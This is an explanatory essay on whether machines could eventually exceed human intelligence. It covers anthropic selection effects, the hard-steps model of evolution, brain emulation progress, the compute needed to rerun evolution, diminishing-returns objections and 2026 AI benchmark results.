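Suppose that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life end up with a species at our level. Now suppose instead that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces such a species. In both cases, everyone who studies the history of their own planet will find that evolution produced intelligence there.

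However rarely intelligence evolves, we would find that it had evolved on our planet, because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to look at the evidence. This is called an observation selection effect. In the same way, interviewing only lottery winners would not show how likely a ticket is to win.

The comparison works only if there are enough planets for somebody to win. The observable universe contains roughly 10²² to 10²⁴ stars. If nothing else existed, odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would make it almost certain that no civilisation arose anywhere, so our existence would be strong evidence against such odds. But the universe may be far larger than the part we can see, perhaps infinite, and in a large enough universe a civilisation would arise somewhere however low the odds.

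Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story about a coin. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, then discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

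Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, here everyone in a room. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000. Finding that you are in one of them therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

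Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Since tails creates a hundred times as many people, you start by favouring tails by 100 to 1. Your room number is then evidence for heads by the same ratio, so the two cancel out.

| Probability of heads | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | 50% | 1% |
| After you learn it is 10 or lower | 99% | 50% |

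With intelligence, we are like people who have not yet learned their room number. There are many civilisations if intelligence evolves easily and few if it doesn't, but in either case every civilisation finds that its own planet produced intelligence. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, this finding does not change the probabilities. Under SIA, the odds of easy intelligence over hard intelligence rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all other evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds under SIA would still favour easy intelligence by 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

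That is a strong conclusion to draw without any fossil evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept this implication, partly because SIA also defeats the Doomsday argument. For those who do not, SIA is a poor basis for the evolutionary argument.

SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, either. If intelligence usually arose early in a planet's life, few civilisations would find that their own evolution took 4.5 billion years, as ours did. Under SIA, the best explanation for why we see no aliens is that civilisations like ours are common but something stops them from spreading between the stars.

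Whitmire raises a different objection to treating our existence as uninformative, in an argument about the origin of life that appears in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). He holds that we should ask how probable the evidence was before it occurred, even though we know it did. By that test, life on Earth favours the view that life starts easily. But the result depends on how we describe the evidence. If life is hard to start, it was unlikely to start on this particular planet, but not unlikely to start on some planet, given enough of them.

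Nobody has settled these questions. A cautious approach is to use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which does not initially support the evolutionary argument, and look for facts that a selection effect would not guarantee.

### Carter's hard steps

One such fact is when we appeared. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans evolved about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and that the Sun would burn steadily for a total of about 10 billion years. There is no obvious reason for these periods to be of similar length, since biology sets the first and nuclear physics the second.

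Carter considered how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers if a planet stayed habitable forever. If it took far less time than the Sun lasts, we would expect to have evolved when the Earth was much younger. If it took about as long, that would be a coincidence. If it took far longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before intelligent observers evolved, and the few that produced them would tend to do so late. Carter preferred this last explanation, which implies that intelligent life is very rare.

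He attributed the long wait to a few hard steps, meaning transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If a hard step has the same small chance of happening every year, the chance that it happens within a time t is proportional to t. The chance that n such steps happen one after another is proportional to tⁿ. Among the lucky planets that complete all n steps within their habitable lifetime H, the share that have finished by time t is therefore

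(t/H)ⁿ

and the average finishing time is nH/(n + 1). The steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the time left over at the end is about as long as the gap between two of them.

The even spacing is surprising, because some steps may be much harder than others. Hanson explained it with five locks that a burglar picks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but the burglar has only one hour for all five, and we look only at successful attempts. In a typical success, the three hardest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Nobody could tell from these times which lock was the hardest. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take about as long in a successful attempt, because the burglar could succeed only by opening it within the hour.

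The estimated number of hard steps depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. Carter assumed 10 billion years in total, for which the best fit is one step. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite newer estimates that heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide will end complex life in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If one billion years remain, humans appeared 82% of the way through the habitable period and the best fit is four or five steps; if 1.9 billion remain, it is two or three. Both results assume that the evolution of humans was the last step. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) does not make that assumption and finds that, with two billion years left, we could be the fifth step of six.

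The formula also limits how much luck a selection effect could hide. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, about 21% of civilisations would arise as early in their planet's life as ours did (0.8⁷). With a hundred hard steps, only about one in five billion would. So our history probably does not contain hundreds of extremely unlikely steps.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that probably at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps in all, and the emergence of humans was one, the chance that another occurred in those six million years is about 0.5%. But a single hard step would be enough to make human intelligence extraordinarily rare.

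We can learn almost nothing about how improbable each step in our evolution was from when it happened. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) combined the dates of several transitions with deliberately vague starting assumptions and found that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But the dates can only rule out short waits. They cannot distinguish a wait of a hundred billion years from one of a trillion, so the "many orders of magnitude" must come largely from the starting assumptions. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer habitable future implies fewer hard steps, but that even one could make intelligent life extremely rare.

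### Did intelligence have to wait for oxygen?

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. People call these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues argue that a likely event can also look unique.

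One reason is that lineages die out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae get their ability to photosynthesise from a bacterium that an ancestral cell absorbed more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium in much the same way only 90 to 140 million years ago, so the first event was not the one-off that biologists long thought it was. Biologists know of just three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, and if those species had died out a billion years ago, we would probably know nothing about them.

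The first lineage to evolve an innovation can prevent others from repeating it by taking the available food, light or space. Humans may have done this to other hominins. If so, the fact that we are the only species with our abilities today does not show that those abilities were unlikely to evolve.

Mills and colleagues also propose that intelligence arrived late because it had to wait for the environment to become suitable. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason for such a delay if intelligence was easy to evolve. According to Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), oxygen did not settle at the level humans need until about 400 million years ago, so for more than 90% of the Earth's history people could not have lived here. Measured from that date, we arrived fairly quickly. Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens*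 was inevitable.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have waited for the right conditions. But he thinks Mills and colleagues don't explain why the gaps between the steps are roughly equal, why they are also similar to the time the Earth has left, or why we see no civilisations spreading across the universe. On the dates Mills and colleagues use, the gaps average 0.84 billion years and range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion, while about a billion years remain.

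The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Some defenders of the model don't count events as hard steps if they fall close together, so the remaining events will look evenly spaced whether or not the model is true. The lack of visible alien civilisations is harder to explain away, but the obstacle could come after intelligence evolves. Perhaps civilisations arise often and destroy themselves, or travel between stars is impractical.

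Hanson also describes a kind of luck that we can't detect from the dates of evolutionary events. A lineage may get only one chance at something and be stuck with the result. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an early nervous system that spreads everywhere and leaves no room for a rival. If most such systems could never develop into a human brain, most planets would never produce one. On the few planets that began with a suitable system, later evolution would proceed at a normal pace, and the fossil record would not show how lucky they had been.

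The Earth scientist Andrew Watson combines both accounts. In *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life* (2008), his best guess was that there were about four hard steps. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), he accepts that some steps had to wait while earlier ones changed the planet. Photosynthesis, for example, began roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. If there are n hard steps, the planet stays habitable for H years and the delays add up to D years, the average finishing time becomes (nH + D)/(n + 1). With D at 1.5 billion years and H at 5.7 billion, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. He suggests that the steps were oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and the emergence of humans.

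Astronomers may be able to test these ideas. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, nearly all planets with life should lack an oxygen-rich atmosphere, but if Mills and colleagues are right, such atmospheres should be common on planets that are old enough.

That test will not decide the evolutionary argument, however, because engineers do not have to invent photosynthesis or a cell with a nucleus to build an intelligent machine. Even if both took extraordinary luck to evolve, intelligence might still be easy to design. It would be a more serious problem for the argument if brains also needed such luck, and other animals provide some evidence on whether they did.

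### Octopuses, crows and elephants

A selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that any other lineage did. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), finding bats here makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first, because people could have existed without bats. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals outside our line of descent.

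The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

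Similar traits sometimes evolve independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. From cases involving intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolving the abilities of a crow or an elephant from the first simple nervous systems was probably not extremely hard. If that part of the path to human intelligence had required a one-in-a-billion accident, we would expect to find those abilities only among our own ancestors.

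The inference has gaps. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same distant ancestor, and the origin of nerve cells could have been very unlikely. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that later made complex brains possible. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor. A crow's brain might also work in a way that could never develop into anything like ours, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a step towards a machine that can run a business.

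The animals that evolved intelligence independently of us also fall short of our level. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three ways to interpret the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist, the common ancestor of these animals may have had an unusually promising kind of brain, or the last step from a chimpanzee or a crow to a human may be hard. We should expect clever animals in all three cases.

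Mills and colleagues argue that the last step may be smaller than it seems. Other species use tools, solve problems, follow another animal's gaze and pass on learned behaviour, and researchers have struggled to find any single ability that is unique to humans and explains our technology. This shows that many species have the ingredients, but not how likely they are to come together in one species to the degree they did in ours.

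The first species to reach human-level intelligence may stop others from following, as people may have done to the Neanderthals. We should therefore expect to be the only such species today whether the last step is easy or hard, so our being alone does not show that it is hard. Even if Neanderthals were our equals, they would not settle how hard the step is, because they inherited much of their large brain from an ancestor they shared with us.

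So the evolutionary argument still holds, but it is weaker than Chalmers's version suggests, because extreme luck could have played a part in the origin of nerve cells or in the last step to humans. Even if finding the human design took enormous luck, that luck has already occurred, and engineers, unlike evolution, can study the brain that resulted.

### If humans died out

If people became extinct and left no intelligent machines behind, could another species capable of technology arise, and would a few million years be enough? Watson sees no fundamental reason why such a species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, although the oxygen record may shorten that to 400 million.

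The biosphere's remaining life is more than 300 times as long as three million years, so a species at our level could be likely to appear before the biosphere ends but unlikely to appear in the next three million years. Suppose that such a species has the same chance of appearing each year, and the average wait is W. The chance that one appears within a time t is then 1 − e^(−t/W).

| Average wait | Chance within 3 million years | Chance within 1 billion years |
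|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 million years | 3% | almost 100% |
| 400 million years | 0.7% | 92% |
| 10 billion years | 0.03% | 10% |

A species with human-level intelligence took roughly 400 million years to appear once there was enough oxygen, but the true average wait could be far longer. The selection effect matters most for this estimate, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where no such species had appeared. The average wait from now on could also be shorter, because today's animals have larger brains than those of 400 million years ago.

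Apes would have the best start. Our own line went from an ancestor shared with chimpanzees to *Homo sapiens* in about six million years, and most of the growth in brain size came in the last three million. But the lines leading to chimpanzees and bonobos, to gorillas, and to orangutans have been separate from ours for roughly 6, 9 and 14 million years. Together, that is 29 million years of evolution without another species at our level, even if we ignore extinct branches. If each line had a one-in-ten chance of producing such a species per million years, the chance that none would have done so by now is only about 5%. At that rate, the three surviving lines would have about a 60% chance of producing one within the next three million years, so 60% is a rough upper limit. The ape record doesn't give us a lower limit, because our own line is the only one that has succeeded.

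The true chance is probably much closer to the bottom of that range. All the other great apes are endangered, and a disaster that killed eight billion people spread over every continent would probably kill them too. Other candidates would need to change more. Most octopuses live for only a year or two, so they have little time to use what they learn, and they cannot light fires under water. Crows have no hands, and a much heavier brain would make it harder to fly. Elephants live long and have dexterous trunks, but they reproduce slowly. The small mammals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago took nearly all the time since then to evolve into us.

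The claim also requires a species that surpasses the ablest people alive today, and natural selection might not produce one directly. A lineage that was slowly becoming more intelligent would start to farm, write and build as soon as it could, as ours did, so the members of its first civilisation would be about as intelligent as we are. To go further, they would need genetic selection, intelligent machines or more time to evolve. We went from writing to computers in about 5,000 years. A successor might take longer, because we have burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach, and three million years is far too short for more to form. But even a delay of 100,000 years would be small compared with the millions of years such a species would probably take to evolve.

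## Whether machines could exceed human intelligence, given ample time

In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers said the evolutionary argument should be secondary to one based on copying the brain, because our own evolution may have depended on luck. The human brain already exists, and engineers could copy it however unlikely it was to evolve.

### The emulation argument

An emulation, as Chalmers uses the word, is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the original behaves. His argument runs:

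1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of the brain would be intelligent.
4. So, unless something stops people from using that capacity, there will be human-level artificial intelligence.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart or kidney appear to. The second premise depends on the idea that a computer can simulate small-scale physical processes to any desired accuracy. The third follows from measuring intelligence by behaviour.

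The philosopher J. R. Lucas attacked the first premise in 1961 using a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. The theorem shows that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement they cannot prove. Lucas thought a mathematician could see that the statement was true, and so could not be a machine following those rules. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and a person whose thinking followed an enormously complicated set of rules could not be sure they were.

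The physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument and concluded that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that Penrose still treats the brain as mechanical, so engineers could build devices that exploit the same processes. But if Penrose is right, faster computers won't be enough, and engineers will first have to find these processes and learn to control them. That might add centuries, which matters a lot to a forecast for 2100 but very little to a bound of three million years.

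Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, denied that people think by applying explicit rules to symbols. He allowed that the brain might work mechanically in some other way, for example as a network of simple units that adjust their connections. Today's leading AI systems are networks of roughly that kind, so his objection applies better to the programs of the 1970s than to current ones.

John Searle's objection concerns the third premise. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. But the man does give the right answers, and the claim is only about what a machine can do. Chalmers also holds that copying the brain's internal computational structure would copy understanding and consciousness, though his argument doesn't need this.

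The argument would fail if the mind were not physical, changed what the brain does, and could not be reproduced. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. He sees little evidence for this stronger view, but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

Other critics held that intelligence depends on having a body and living in a culture. If so, engineers can simulate those too, with more resources. Chalmers guessed that simulating individual brain cells and their connections would take until the end of this century, that the remaining detail inside neurons would take another century, and that the body and its surroundings would take one more. He admitted that these guesses were not science. If the work takes a thousand times longer than he guessed, it will take about 300,000 years, a tenth of the time available.

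### How far brain emulation has come

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its connections, measurements of how its cells behave, and a computer that can run the resulting model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists complete maps for only two kinds of animal, a tiny worm and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped pieces of mouse and human brain were about one cubic millimetre each. The human piece, less than a millionth of the brain, contained some 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

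Recording a living brain is harder than mapping a dead one. By 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best results covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system, usually too slowly to catch individual nerve impulses. In mice the record was about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult, but they see no such barrier to mapping, because preserved tissue doesn't change while technicians slice and photograph it. A long time would therefore be enough to scan a human brain, but researchers would still need to learn how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its shape and connections, which they can't yet do even for small animals.

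*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a brain's wiring map as a large table in which the entry Aᵢⱼ gives the number of connections from neuron j to neuron i. The map omits the exact strength of each connection, how long a signal takes to cross it, and how readily each cell fires. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps crudely in a model of the fly brain, giving every neuron the same properties and scaling all the connections by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model still predicted how real circuits for feeding and grooming respond. This is encouraging, although a fly's wiring fixes much more of its behaviour than a mammal's does, since mammals depend more on learning.

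In 2026 researchers released a map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that links the brain to the body. It has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). People were soon posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games, but Mineault looked for the code and found that most of these demonstrations did not run the full loop from senses to movement. The fly that played the music game Beat Saber, for example, had learned one track and could not manage others. Eon Systems made a more serious claim in March. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon had not yet released the part that joined the brain to the body.

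Lifelike movement would be weak evidence of a faithful emulation anyway. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring to the simulated body of a fly, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly, although worms have no legs, because the trained network made up for everything the worm's wiring lacked. An apparent emulation of a person might likewise talk fluently because of the software around it. If it really were more capable than any human, it would show that machines can exceed human intelligence, wherever its abilities came from. But their source matters to the emulation argument, which is attractive because a faithful copy would have all the original's abilities, including those nobody thought to train.

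Estimates of the cost of mapping a brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, new methods could now produce the entire map in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. At the same price, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $120 billion, and probably more, since human neurons are larger. This projection is optimistic and comes from someone who works on the subject, but the total would be less than the Apollo programme cost in today's money.

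### The cost of running evolution again

Engineers could instead imitate evolution, which first produced intelligence, by varying programs, testing them and keeping the best. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take if the computer had to simulate all the nerve activity in our evolutionary past.

One estimate of the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems starts with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. The estimate allows for a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To repeat all of it in one year, a computer would have to simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons at their normal speed.

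The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations a second, and one that follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models might take 10¹⁰, while models that lump many neurons together might need only one to ten per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give the total as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The top of this range is 10³⁴ × 10¹⁰. The bottom is harder to reproduce, because even one operation a second for each neuron gives 10³⁴, so the true range may begin 1,000 times higher.

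The fastest scientific supercomputers now perform a little over 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| | Cheapest case | Most expensive case |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second for a one-year run | 10³¹ | 10⁴⁴ |
| Shortfall of a 10¹⁸ machine | 13 powers of ten | 26 powers of ten |
| Shortfall if the run lasts a million years | 7 powers of ten | 20 powers of ten |

Even the least demanding case would take a machine of that speed ten trillion years, about 700 times the age of the universe. Finishing within a million years would require a machine at least ten million times faster.

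It would make more sense to spend the time building better computers than to start a million-year run on present ones, though. Shulman and Bostrom noted that ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, someone who waited 40 years could do the same work in one year on a machine a million times as fast.

Computers can't improve at that rate for ever. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erased only one bit, which is a generous assumption, 10³¹ operations a second would need about 30 gigawatts. That is the output of some thirty large power stations, and a rich civilisation could supply it. But 10⁴⁴ operations a second would need more than a million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even a single year's computing at that rate, spread over a million years,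 would need more than all of that sunlight. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less energy, but nobody has built one on a useful scale.

So a long time and better hardware might be enough for the case that needs the least computation, but the case that needs the most also requires a more efficient search. Evolution leaves plenty of room for improvement. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a mediocre design that an engineer would abandon. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, using tests that become steadily harder. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such improvements would reduce the computation needed by five, 10 or 25 powers of ten. A reduction of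 25 would nearly close the largest gap in the table by itself, but a reduction of five would not quite close even the smallest.

The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment for testing the programs. Simulating one atom by atom would be hopeless, but Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. This seems right, since much of nature has nothing to do with reasoning. Luck is a worse problem, because if human intelligence needed a rare accident, one faithful rerun of the Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it.

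AI companies have used a method that takes far less computation than rerunning evolution. Their largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations in total, whereas the least computationally demanding rerun of evolution would take about 3 × 10³⁸. This comparison slightly overstates the companies' efficiency, because their systems learn from text that people wrote and so start with much of what evolution and human culture had already produced.

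### From human level to above it

The claim requires a machine more intelligent than the ablest person, not just one as intelligent as the average person. Chalmers argues from average machine intelligence to this higher level using the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more of it. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give parents more intelligent children.

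Emulation has the same limitation. A perfect emulation of a person would be exactly as intelligent as that person, and once an emulation was accurate enough, more accuracy would not make it more intelligent.

Brain emulation could still help in other ways. An emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would complete 40 years of work in about two weeks. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, and a fast copy of a great physicist would still be poor at whatever she was poor at. But given the same number of hours, it would outperform any living physicist at physics. Fast copies of the best people in every field might together outperform all of us, although they would be a team, not a single mind. Researchers could also alter a copy, see whether it thought better, and go back to the original if it didn't. If emulations are conscious, these would be experiments on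 people, and there would be strong reasons to forbid many of them. All of these approaches start with emulation and rely on something else to extend it.

Machine learning looks extendible, because if a learning program reached human level, its makers could improve it, train it for longer or give it more to learn from. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered that a small, finite extension is enough to take a machine from human level to above it.

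### Is there room above us?

Chalmers argues that the ablest people are unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently. We are also probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built a civilisation, since we were the first on Earth to do so. Many of the constraints on brains, moreover, have nothing to do with intelligence itself. A computer's size isn't limited by the width of a birth canal, and it can draw far more power than a body could supply.

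Human intelligence might be at a local peak, where every small change to a mind like ours would make it worse. Much better minds might then be possible but unreachable by gradual improvement. Chalmers considers this unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways that at least one change would probably help. Designers can also switch to a quite different design, as they did when they built aeroplanes instead of improving on birds. If some people think much better than average, the average brain isn't at a peak, and the genetic variation among people suggests that the best existing brains aren't either.

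The AI researcher and philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers could never create a superintelligence, because they can't create anything beyond the class of ordinary computers. Chalmers points out that if brains are ordinary computers in this sense, that class already includes mice, apes and Einstein, and nobody has given a reason to think that Einstein was near the top of its range of intelligence.

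Aaronson's point in *The Singularity Is Far*, that all general computers can simulate one another, seems to count against the possibility of vastly superior minds, since they might differ from ours only in speed. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of computation, answers that the theorem assumes unlimited time and memory. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps work through everything a human being does, but no such ant exists, and the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. Simulating a fast machine would be just as impractical for a person. Someone who carried out one step a second by hand would need 32 billion years to follow a single second of a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. "Only faster" can therefore mean a larger difference than any between two people. Aaronson's point also concerns whether we could understand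 a higher mind in principle, while the claim that machines could exceed human intelligence is about whether they would outperform us.

### Diminishing returns

In the most substantial objections, intelligence above the human level is possible, but each improvement will be harder than the last. The writer Ramez Naam, whose argument is quoted and criticised in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposes that designing a mind with twice the intelligence takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 70% as intelligent as itself. If the team has an intelligence of 1 and does one unit of work, the AI does two units, which yields an intelligence of √2, or about 70% of the AI's 2.

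He gives the AI too little time. The 70% figure is based on only one unit of time, but by his own rule the team needed four units of work, and so four units of time, to reach level 2. In the same four units of time, the AI would do eight units of work and reach √8, or 2.83. Its successor would reach 3.36, the next 3.67, and the series would approach 4 without passing it.

Naam is right that nothing explodes under this rule. But the first step has already produced a machine more intelligent than its makers, which is roughly what the claim asserts. The ceiling also depends on how long each generation works. If each had a thousand times as long, the series would approach 4,000 instead of 4. Suppose the difficulty is much worse, and each extra unit of intelligence doubles the work. The ceiling then rises only from 4 to about 16, but it still rises. (Intelligence here means nothing more than the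 ability to do AI research, so the numbers should not be taken as IQs.)

Some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, get harder very rapidly as they grow. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that the proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that people rarely need either. Researchers have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines play both far better than people.

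Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the most careful case for diminishing returns, starting from evidence that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies spent vastly more on research as the return on each unit of effort fell eighteen-fold.

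He adds that a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If engineers can speed up only the part of a program that takes nine-tenths of its running time, the program will never run more than ten times as fast. Performance also tends to grow more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly steady gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

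This is strong evidence against assuming that a machine will improve itself a thousandfold in a year or two, which is the assumption Thorstad targets. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He also points out that steady growth of 2% a year, far too slow for an explosion, would still multiply intelligence a thousandfold in about 350 years. At 0.01% a year it would take 69,000 years, which is about 2% of three million. A century-long bottleneck, or a factory that takes decades to build, hardly matters over three million years.

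More time does not help if the gains shrink too fast. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% improvement that leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21%, however many generations follow. If the nth improvement is instead 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), the gains still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, and intelligence doubles after about 620 generations. Because both series begin with 10% and 5%, someone who watched only the first few generations of machines would find it hard to tell which series they were in.

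Even the first series makes the claim false only if its ceiling is below the ablest human. If the series began at that person's level, machines would stop about 21% higher, on whatever measure is used, and the claim would be true. The objections from diminishing returns therefore matter much more to Good's intelligence explosion than to a bound of a few million years, which could be met even if people made every improvement themselves.

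### What machines could do by late 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. Recent test results make that claim much harder to defend, although they fall well short of showing that AI is generally superior to humans.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a player into unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.5% soon after the release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, gives two scores for Astra on 3 September: 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9% on a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treated the lower score as the fair comparison between models and said it was not claiming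 that Astra had general intelligence. The higher score is still relevant here, because the claim concerns what a system can do, and a system can include better memory software. But because the score changed by 37 points with the surrounding software, it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a setting that no one had prepared for it.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched it in July 2025. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch considered the test too easy to be useful. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the corrections couldn't account for a rise that large.

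METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so this figure is best read as a sign that the model's ability exceeded the test's range. A correction in March had already lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. The model also fails half the tasks at its estimated length, a failure rate that few employers would accept from a person.

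Open-ended work shows the weaknesses more clearly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and its models were older than Astra. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

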